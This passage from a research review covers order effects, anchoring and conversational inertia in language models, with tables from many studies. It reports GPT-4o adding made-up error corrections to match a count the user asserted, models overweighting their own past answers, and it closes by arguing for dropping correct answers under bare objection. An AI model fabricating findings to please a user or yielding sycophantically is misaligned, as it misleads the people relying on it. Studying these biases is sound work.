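| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Random variation between answers could explain some of the unequal scores, but it would favour each order about equally often, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4o showed primacy in one format and recency in the other. Because the direction changed with the format, neither is a fixed property of the model. A consistency test should use separate prompts, because Claude recognised that two lists contained the same findings when it was given both together, yet scored 22.5 percent of the pairs differently when it was given the lists separately.

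Hämäläinen ran both tests in January 2025 and asked for immediate answers, so the percentages say little about current models that reason first.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses richer evidence, drawn from records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. In one trial from 1800, a woman testified that George Gowens had torn a banknote from her hand, and an officer testified that she was drunk when she reported the loss. A model divided each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength. Other models then played the court. They received the evidence over three rounds, with the strongest prosecution evidence either first or last, and gave a verdict after each round.

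Cheng and colleagues report that models convicted more often when the strongest prosecution evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They interpret this as a primacy effect, but much of the difference reflects which evidence the models had seen so far, rather than bias. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases when it had seen the strongest part of the prosecution's case and in 22 percent when it had seen the weakest. Only the verdicts after the third round are based on the same evidence in both orders and can test whether order alone changes the verdict.

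The conviction rate also fell over the rounds when the strongest evidence came first. Correct updating would lower the rate too if the later evidence favoured the defendant.

In another version, Cheng and colleagues kept only evidence that did not favour the defence. They either grouped causally connected pieces, so that each round formed part of a coherent story, or separated them. The models convicted more often when the pieces were grouped. But the researchers, following a psychological theory of how jurors decide, had told the models to judge by how well the evidence fitted together as an explanation. The result therefore shows that models can imitate a juror who prefers a good story, but not that they have this preference without the instruction.

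### Why early and late evidence can count for more

People who hear a long list usually remember the first and last items best. Language models often show a similar pattern when they have to find a fact in a long text. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue that this pattern in language models arises from what models have to retrieve during training, combined with the direction in which they read.

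Three small models were trained from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models learned to start from the beginning, as people often do. When the task was to repeat only the last few words, up to seven, they became better at recalling words near the end. Two of the models then learned both tasks together, and they recalled words best at the two ends of the list and worst in the middle. The third and largest, with about a billion parameters, recalled nearly everything but still tended to start from one end or the other.

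The recency effect follows directly from the training task, which most often required the last words. Primacy needs another explanation, since repeating the whole list makes every word equally important. Salvatore and colleagues trace it to left-to-right processing. A typical language model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so the first word can influence how the model processes the entire list, while the last can influence only what follows the list.

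Two results support this explanation. An older type of network that also reads from left to right showed strong primacy on the same task, but a model that reads the list in both directions did not. The researchers also disrupted the layers in which the first token received an unusually large share of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes. Overall recall fell, most of all for the first word, but recall of the last few words hardly changed.

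These experiments concern memory rather than belief. A frontier model is unlikely to forget one of ten short findings, but it could still give them unequal weight. The same account may help explain why the direction of the effect varies between tasks. In the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the models had to continue a running sequence, where recent words are usually the best guide, and they gave recent flips more weight. In the biology task, the answer could depend on any of the findings, and all three models that answered without reasoning gave more weight to the early ones.

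Of the four models that reasoned first, only Qwen3 did. A model that reasons can restate an early finding just before it answers, which makes that finding recent text too. This explanation is a guess, since Igoe and colleagues link the change to the way the model responds but do not identify a mechanism.

### When order should matter

Order invariance does not apply when the order changes what the evidence means, most clearly with corrections. Suppose the user from the washing machine example reports the humming and then writes, "Sorry, the noise I mentioned was the dryer." The belief that the pump has failed should go from 0.63 back to 0.30. If the apology comes first, it must refer to some earlier noise, so the humming is new evidence and the belief should end at 0.63.

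When reports describe something that changes, their dates matter. If one report records a pump working in March and another records it failing a test in May, the May report is the better guide to the pump's current condition. This depends on the dates, so the model should give the same answer whichever report comes first in the text. An experimenter can shuffle dated reports to check whether a model relies on their dates or their position.

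When messages have no dates, it is often reasonable to assume that a later one describes a later situation. Salvatore and colleagues cite research suggesting that human memory similarly favours recent information because things that came up recently in news articles, emails and social media posts are more likely to come up again. A model with the same tendency may do well in ordinary conversations and still make errors in an experiment where nothing changes.

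Order can also reveal what a speaker considers important. An employer who begins a reference with "unreliable" probably means it to count for more than a trait at the end. The order in Hämäläinen's experiment was random, but the models were not told this, so they could have treated the first traits as the most important. That would justify some primacy, but not the recency that all three models showed when they scored the candidates separately.

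## An arbitrary number shown before an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number (the anchor) on later estimates, with a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. People then estimated what percentage of United Nations members are African. Their median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

A prompt for a language model can take the same form:

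> A wheel of fortune has just stopped at 80. Do more or fewer than 80 percent of washing machines last ten years? Estimate the percentage that do.

A second copy of the prompt has 20 in place of 80. Suppose the model estimates 50 percent after the 80 and 35 percent after the 20. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

(50 − 35) / (80 − 20) = 0.25

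An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor did. If the model's answer is a weighted average of the anchor and the estimate it would have given without one, the index is the anchor's weight. In this example, the weight is a quarter and the estimate without an anchor would be 40, since 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 and 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35.

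The chance that a wheel stops at 80 doesn't depend on how long washing machines last, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the correct index is 0. Any movement of the estimate towards 80 is conversational momentum.

### The original question in six small models

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Tversky and Kahneman's question served as a positive control, where an effect should appear if the method works. For each anchor, Valencia-Clavijo measured the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to compute the average answer.

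| Model | Average answer after 10 | Average answer after 65 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 63.0 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-2B | 25.7 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 38.0 | 49.8 | 0.22 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32.1 | 42.5 | 0.19 |
| Phi-2 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 0.09 |
| People (medians) | 25 | 45 | 0.36 |

All six models gave higher answers after the higher number. Llama's index is above 1 because, after the number 10, it put nearly all its probability on 0 percent, well below the anchor. That looks more like an odd continuation of the text than an estimate pulled towards 10.

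The models' training data may include this famous experiment, so Valencia-Clavijo also asked about five other groups of countries, with two pairs of anchors for each. The higher anchor raised the average answer in 58 of the 60 comparisons. The size of the shift varied widely, even within one model. When the anchor changed from 10 to 65, Llama's average answer rose by 46 points for members of the European Union and fell by 6 for English-speaking countries.

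Valencia-Clavijo then divided the prompt into the sentence about the wheel, the comparison, the final question and the number itself. Each of these four parts can be present or absent, which gives 16 versions. The number's contribution to an answer is how much adding the number changes that answer's log-probability, averaged over the eight versions that lack it. The high anchor usually contributed more than the low one in Gemma and Phi-2, but less in GPT-Neo, even though GPT-Neo's estimates still rose.

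This mismatch may arise because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 answers. An anchor that makes "60%" more probable and "10%" less probable can leave that average unchanged, so the average is a poor measure of whether estimates move towards the anchor.

### How often larger models shift

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used a reasoning model to draft 100 questions, which human annotators then filtered and checked. In 60 of them, the user first asks for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The model answers "Higher" or "Lower", and the user then asks for the number. The other 40 put a sentence about a slot machine before a question such as how much a pelican weighs.

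The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition for most models. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4, the lower end of the range they give for people. A slot-machine question counted as anchored if the number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20 percent on average.

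| Model | Comparison questions anchored | Slot-machine questions anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Across both kinds of question, the share ranged from 22 percent for the large Qwen3 model to about 60 percent for the smallest Qwen. These figures may overstate anchoring because both measures of size ignore direction, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor could also count.

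The large Qwen3 model shifted on only 2 of 40 questions in the slot-machine column, which is the better test of irrationality. Results in the comparison column hardly improve from GPT-4o to the reasoning models, possibly because the number in a comparison can be a hint.

### When the number could be a hint

People who ask whether a repair costs more than 200 euros often have some reason to think that 200 is near the price. A listener who takes the number into account is using evidence, as with other cues that carry some information. How much weight it deserves depends on what the listener already knows. If the errors in the listener's own estimate and in the hint are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the best weight for the hint is

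(own error)² / [(own error)² + (hint's error)²]

where each error is the typical size of a miss. With an own error of 10 points and a hint that misses by 20, the weight is 0.20. If the listener knows more and misses by only 5, the weight falls to 0.06. For a number from a wheel the weight is always 0, however little the listener knows.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports results that match both extremes of this formula. On general-knowledge questions, the median index of the open model gpt-oss-120B was exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, which the model could know nothing about, the median was between 0.90 and 1.01, depending on the rest of the prompt. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information available for these questions, so using it may have been rational. Questions on which the model has partial knowledge would be more revealing,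 but the experiment included none.

Confidence seems to matter more than accuracy in whether a model resists an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) summarises an earlier finding from *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) that models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A reader who took the anchor as a weak hint would show the same pattern, since new evidence should change a firm belief less than a tentative one. Confidence can therefore predict which models will change their estimates, but not whether the change is a mistake.

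The user can also assert the number as a fact, the opposite extreme from spinning a wheel. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave models 123 short passages, each with three to seven language errors. The prompt stated that the passage had two more or two fewer errors than it did. Four GPT and Claude models changed their reported counts by 82 to 94 percent of the difference, equivalent to an index of 0.82 to 0.94. Two Gemini models had an index of about 0.05 or less, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so they may simply have been reluctant to report errors.

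In one case, GPT-4o found one of four errors when the prompt gave no count. When told there were six, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, including four for spaces that did not exist. Yang notes that imitation or obedience to the prompt could explain the results as well as anchoring could. The model could have checked the user's count against the passage, though believing the count might be reasonable before reading the passage.

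A cleaner comparison keeps the number the same and changes only its stated origin. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes such a design for recent models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The anchors are the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, so a true value of 120 gives 180 and 80. In one condition they are said to come from an unrelated random-number generator, and in the other from a "reliable reference source". Jhang computes an index for each condition on a logarithmic scale, then subtracts the random-generator index from the reliable-source index.

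If the index is 0.2 for the random source and 0.7 for the reliable one, the difference is 0.5. The model distinguishes between the sources, but the 0.2 is still an error. A difference of 0 could come from a model that shifts its estimate equally toward every number or, as Jhang notes, from one that already has the answer and rightly ignores both. Telling these apart requires reporting the index for the random source separately.

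### Where the anchor acts inside the network

Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1. They used activation patching, running the model on an intact prompt and a corrupted one. They then restored internal values from the intact run, one word and one layer at a time, to see which brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, but they traced only ten questions, all chosen because the model's answers to them had shifted.

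Owusu and colleagues traced the pathways in more detail with 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. A sentence about a slot machine contained the low or high anchor. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length, so any difference had to come from the number, not the extra sentence.

The experiment used two Qwen and two Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and one model in each pair had chat training. Low anchors lowered the average answer in all four models and high anchors raised it. Adding the two shifts gives an index of roughly 0.34 for the Qwen chat model and 0.09 for the Llama chat model.

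The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred the correct answer to the anchor. They scored the model's components and the connections between them by how much each contributed to the change in that preference when the anchor was shown. They then kept only the highest-scoring parts at their control values and filled in the rest from the run with the anchor. Small sets of connections recovered the control preference much better than small sets of components did, so anchoring in these models is easier to describe as a path through the network than as the effect of a few components.

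About two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and the connections found with one anchor worked almost as well for the other. In Llama, these connections were mostly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring is not always "shallow".

Chat training left the broad location unchanged but altered which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the untuned Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the difference from the control. The set found in the chat version recovered only 29 percent when tested in the untuned model. Anyone who disables these connections to remove anchoring would have to recheck the result after further training.

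### What reduces the effect

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two chat models. The table gives the share of all questions that they still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to revise the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
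| Further training on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard for the answer before reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Setting a standard first gave the largest improvement, but only on comparison questions, where the anchor might be a hint. The share fell in both models on those questions. On slot-machine questions, where the anchor was certainly irrelevant, the share rose from 29 to 33 percent in Llama and from 35 to 50 percent in Qwen. Instructions to ignore the anchor may not work either. Jhang cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite such instructions.

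Huang and colleagues see reasoning as the most promising remedy because their two reasoning models shifted least often, but those models also differed from the others in size and training. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made a closer comparison by varying how much the same model could reason before answering. Across seven models released since 2025, an anchor in a management scenario moved answers by an average of 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shift.

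Reasoning length varied only over a narrow range. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 used only 118. Five anchoring scenarios were also too few to rule out a modest benefit from reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the anchoring effect in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth (p = 0.057).

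### Anchors from earlier turns

Few experiments place the anchor in an earlier turn, where a stray number would often appear in a long conversation. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a design that moves an anchor through eight sentence positions, but within a single context and with no exchange of messages. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), models negotiate prices, and some sellers have instructions to use anchoring. The results largely matched those from people, and a reasoning model was less susceptible. But a seller's opening price can reveal what the seller will accept, so a buyer who responds to it is not necessarily making a mistake.

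Huang and colleagues ask their comparison questions one turn before they ask for the estimate. Their results cannot show whether this delay weakens the anchor, because they never put the same comparison and the request for an estimate in one message. Measuring the effect of delay would require keeping the anchor's wording fixed and varying only the number of unrelated turns after it.

The comparison format also leaves the model's own "Higher" or "Lower" in the context when it makes its estimate. In the tracing experiment, the user's number affected the estimate, but this one-word reply had almost no effect. The experiment covered only six questions and one model. A reply that commits the model to a full answer could have a much larger effect.

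## The model's own earlier answer

In the washing machine example, the model's reply of "30 percent" is still in the context when the user reports the humming. That reply adds no evidence about the pump, because the model produced it from the user's question and its own training, both of which it still has.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of a model's first answer by giving models the same conversation with and without that answer. Psychologists cannot do this with people, because people remember what they said.

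### Advice from a model that does not exist

The main experiment uses Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma chooses between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and gets about three in four right. The researchers read its confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters. These raw probabilities are too extreme, so they divide the log-odds by 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 0.99 into 0.80. They chose 3.3 because it best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

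A second prompt repeats the exchange and adds advice from another language model. It gives the adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 percent, and the option the adviser chose. The adviser is fictitious, so the researchers can make it agree, disagree or offer no choice. In half the conditions, they also replace Gemma's first answer with "xx". Gemma then answers again, and they measure its confidence in the option it chose first, even if it has switched.

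The stated accuracy provides an exact reference. Suppose Gemma is 80 percent confident, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy picks the other option. The adviser will do this 30 percent of the time if Gemma is right and 70 percent of the time if Gemma is wrong:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 are a probability of 0.63, so if the adviser disagrees, Gemma should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, Gemma's confidence should rise from 0.80 to 0.90. Without advice, it should stay at 0.80. None of these values depends on whether Gemma can see its first answer.

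The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent. According to the prompt, the adviser trained on the same dataset, so the two models may share mistakes. In this example, shared mistakes would make the disagreement even weaker evidence.

### Stubbornness and oversensitivity in one model

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its earlier answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma changed 39.2 percent of the visible answers and 85.0 percent of the hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer.

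The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the final confidence in the first answer and the correct posterior. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | Gemma, answer hidden | Gemma, answer shown | GPT-4o, answer hidden | GPT-4o, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 | −15.4 | +13.6 |
| Agreeing | +5.1 | +9.0 | −1.5 | +4.7 |
| Opposing | −30.0 | +8.6 | −31.2 | −25.0 |

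When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden and it received no advice, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Showing it the answer raised its confidence by 21 points, though this provided no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect, pushing Gemma's confidence in an earlier answer it couldn't see 30 points too low. When Gemma could see its answer, the two errors largely cancelled, and in a larger Gemma with 27 billion parameters the remaining error was under one point. An experimenter who tested only this condition, the closest to an ordinary chat, would have concluded that the larger model weighs opposing advice almost perfectly.

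When GPT-4o could see its first answer, it changed that answer 0.7 percent of the time without advice and 83.8 percent of the time after opposing advice. The same model can therefore seem very hard or very easy to sway, depending on whether it receives opposing advice. GPT-4o also lost 15 points of confidence just from answering again with its first answer hidden, so the advice did not cause all of its underconfidence.

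Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. When Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, the ratio averaged 2.58 after opposing advice and about 1.1 after agreeing advice. In the example above, a ratio of 2.58 would lower Gemma's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 instead of 0.63, and Gemma would switch answers.

They conclude that models treat agreeing and disagreeing advice differently, and they argue that plain sycophancy doesn't explain this because it should inflate the effect of agreement too. But the ratios compare changes in probability, and a confident model's probability can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose a model starts at 0.95, gets advice that is 80 percent accurate, and always gives that advice twice the weight it should in log-odds. Its ratio will be 3.3 if the adviser disagrees and 1.3 if the adviser agrees. An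 equal overreaction to all advice could therefore produce much of the reported difference.

The evidence for the overreaction to opposing advice is stronger. The researchers used more questions, hid the answers, and found the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half of the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence at which it switched half of the time |
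|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time gives answers with a likelihood ratio of 1, and the prompt states that 50 percent is chance. Yet when this adviser disagreed, Gemma changed half of the answers it had held with a confidence of 0.77, or about 5 decibans. Gemma may have treated the mention of a second opinion as a sign that it mattered, which is often true in conversation but contradicts the figure in the prompt.

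### Copying, or loyalty to its own answer

A model could stick to its visible answer by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two two-digit numbers is even, a question it always gets right, and in some prompts replaced its answer with the wrong one. A model that only copied would keep right and wrong answers equally often. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases and the right one in 8.8 percent, so it was still processing the question. This rules out pure copying but not a weaker tendency to copy, which might matter more on questions where Gemma is unsure.

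Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the first answer were in the context. Gemma changed 17.2 percent of its answers when they were visible and 33.2 percent when they were hidden, a gap nearly as large as in the main experiment.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was visible (33.2 percent) as when it was hidden (31.3 percent). This is close to the opposite of Bayesian updating, in which Gemma would give more weight to another model's answer, which can be new evidence, than to its own, which repeats information it already had.

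*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar "ownership bias" in six recent open models, which gave up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's text made the model's confidence more accurate without retraining, so the effect depends partly on the markers that identify who wrote each message. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tests 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and finds that models can also favour their initial choices when they recall or evaluate the options.

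Trusting an earlier answer can be reasonable. If a model reasoned at length and the software then deleted the reasoning, the answer may be the only record of it. Gemma had answered with a single letter, so there was no earlier reasoning to preserve. This could, however, apply to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which changed 18.1 percent of its answers when they were visible and 42.6 percent when they were hidden.

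These figures come from a July 2025 preprint that has since been followed by a journal version, and the models are now old. The pattern extends beyond latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers to four-option factual questions, using only Gemma's initial confidence, the advice and whether the earlier answer was visible. The same statistical model predicted Gemma's behaviour on maths problems.

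### When the facts arrive one at a time

A model that answers with a single letter has committed to little, but in ordinary use it may write a whole program or a page of calculations before the user has finished explaining the task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces.

In one of their maths problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and then supplies one fact per message. "3 hours" is a reasonable guess before the user mentions the melting. After that, the model should change its answer to 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

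The researchers ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models, using another model to play the user. The tasks included programming, database queries and summaries. Average performance was 39 percent lower than when the models received the original instruction in one message. Models that received the same pieces as a list in one message kept 95 percent of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

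Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores near the top of the range fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Removing the randomness from the models' word choice helped little. When they also removed it from the simulated user, good and bad runs still differed by about 30 points for the two models tested this way. One different word early on can lead to a different first attempt, and later replies build on that attempt. Splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

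Two further versions repeated the user's facts. The scores below are averages over four tasks.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One per message, repeating all earlier facts each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The last two rows are the most informative about momentum. In both, the final message contains every fact, but in one it follows a conversation that adds no facts about the task. With that conversation, GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower.

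Some long exchanges don't have this effect. Neither model got worse when the researchers gave it a document to translate two sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, while a new fact about snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Deleting the model's replies

The earlier conversation contains both the user's fragments of the problem and the model's attempts to solve it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by taking the split maths problems from Laban and colleagues and replacing each of the model's past replies with a placeholder, leaving the user's messages intact. Accuracy partly recovered. In some of the rescued cases, the model had invented a detail and kept using it. In another, it had kept a flawed argument for several turns and then declared the problem impossible.

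The researchers then looked at real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing maps of complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply still in the conversation, the model reused a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. A second model, acting as judge, found that 14 percent of 729 GPT-5.2 responses contained errors or habits carried over from earlier replies.

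Long contexts can also harm performance in general, so for 96 of the flagged responses, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length. The judge no longer found a carried-over error in any of them. This result was nearly guaranteed, because replacing the faulty code with a random piece of other code removes the fault that could be carried over. Some of the errors might also have vanished if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A better comparison would include such a rerun and count all mistakes, not only carried-over ones.

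In the real conversations, deleting all of the model's earlier replies made its responses modestly worse, because users often refer back to what the model wrote. Replacing the old replies with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping the full text. More than a third of the users' later messages made sense without any of the preceding conversation, which helps explain why so much of it wasn't needed.

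### Right and wrong reasoning carried forward alike

Reusing earlier work is sensible if the work was good. It becomes a problem if a model reuses good and bad work equally, a pattern that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They asked GPT-4o to rate how closely the reasoning in a model's final reply followed its previous reply. Most final replies followed it closely, and the distribution of ratings was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong.

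The researchers call this contextual inertia. They also took problems that the model usually solved when it got all the facts at once, and had GPT-4o trace the cause of each wrong final answer. GPT-4o traced between 70 and 90 percent of the errors to an earlier reply that was wrong or misleading. The rest were new mistakes in the last turn.

Both results rely on GPT-4o's reading of the conversations. In the first, Chen and colleagues sorted conversations by whether the final answer was right rather than whether the earlier reasoning was, so a conversation in which the model corrected a bad start would be grouped with the "good" histories. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence about causes because it changes the replies and measures the effect.

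### Stubborn or misled?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because of a misunderstanding between user and model. On their account, a model that lacks information tries to help by guessing what a typical user would want. When the user then adds a fact without objecting to the guess, the model treats this as approval.

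The user's silence could be evidence. If a model writes "assuming none of the snowballs melt" and the user moves on to another point, a listener would normally conclude that the assumption is fine. Silence from the simulated users isn't evidence of this, because they just supply the next fact. A model that keeps its assumption may therefore be applying a rule that works well with real users to an artificial setting.

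Liu and colleagues tested their account with a mediator, a model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which a second model then answers. They gave the mediator a few rules learned from failed conversations. One was to assume that a user who has not approved a solution is dissatisfied with it.

| Model | Full instruction in one message | One fact per message | With the mediator |
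|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered 20 to 24 points for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, adding a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns recovered only 3 points, so forgetting does not seem to be the main problem. But the mediator also removes the old replies, leaving the second model with only the rewritten request, so both explanations predict that it would help.

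Liu and colleagues also argue that some of what the user wants is missing from the conversation, so even a larger model could not infer it. This cannot explain the final answers in these tests, because the user has supplied every fact by the last turn, and models do well when they get the same facts as a list.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to make the user's meaning clear while keeping the old replies in the context. Laban and colleagues came close to this by repeating all the facts in a last message, which recovered about half of what GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had lost. Misunderstanding could account for that half, although a reminder just before the answer might also help for other reasons. The other half of the loss remained even though the request was now complete, which suggests that the earlier replies caused it.

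In some of Chen and colleagues' conversations, the user begins with a complete problem that contains wrong numbers and then explicitly corrects them one by one, so the model doesn't have to interpret the user's silence or guess missing information. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters still solved only 67 percent of these problems. With further training it solved more than 80 percent, so many of its failures were probably avoidable. Both explanations are probably partly right, but misunderstanding alone doesn't explain these results.

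### Training models to let go

Chen and colleagues' remedy starts with conversations in which the model fails more often than it does when it gets all the facts at once. They train the model on these conversations with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. A reply gets one reward for being correct and a smaller one if the original model would probably have written it after seeing the full instruction in one message.

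On maths problems revealed fact by fact, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 from 64 to 86 percent. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 80 percent, so most of the gain came from practice on such conversations and the rest from the extra reward. On the problems with corrections, the extra reward did not help this model (82 percent with it, 84 without). For a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the method also raised accuracy on programming tasks from 37 to 55 percent, although the training used only maths.

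After training, the models still followed their earlier reasoning closely when a conversation had been going well, but less closely when it had been going badly. Belief updating requires this selectivity. A model that ignored all its earlier replies would have to redo good work.

Another approach is to train the model to wait until it has enough information before answering. Chen and colleagues compared RLAAR, a method that does this, with their own. They measured how much of its single-message performance a model keeps in conversation. RLAAR raised the average from 55 to 76 percent, and their method raised it to 74 percent. Waiting keeps bad guesses out of the context, but it doesn't help when the user corrects a fact after the model has answered.

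### Clearing the history of an agent

The problem also affects agents, models that act in many steps and receive feedback after each one. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention inside models as they worked through tasks such as mazes. Each token in a new reply attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, as if the model were filling in a template. As the history grew longer, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the feedback stayed fairly stable. These patterns are consistent with the model imitating its earlier replies, but they do not prove that imitation causes the errors.

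The researchers compared several ways of shortening the history. The table gives average scores over eight kinds of task.

| What stays in the context | Qwen3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| The last six rounds | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Periodic clearing, with a summary | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |
| Periodic clearing, without a summary | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

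Periodic clearing lets the history grow to twelve rounds and then cuts it back to the latest one. It worked at least as well without a summary as with one. Wan and colleagues infer that most of the benefit of summaries comes from removing the old text.

They also used this difference for training. At each step, they had a model choose one action with a long history and one with a short history, then trained it to prefer the action chosen with the short history. The method needs no information about which action was better. With periodic clearing, it raised Qwen3's average from 68.9 to 72.5, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8.

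An agent's history also contains the results of its actions, which are real evidence about its surroundings. Clearing the history removes these results along with the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini did better with its full history on two of the eight tasks, household chores and online shopping. To measure the influence of the replies alone, an experimenter would have to delete them and keep the results.

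## A user who disagrees, with and without a reason

If users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, an objection is evidence that the answer is wrong, even when the user gives no reason. This is the best argument in defence of a model that drops a correct answer because a user wrote "I don't think that's right", although doing so looks irrational.

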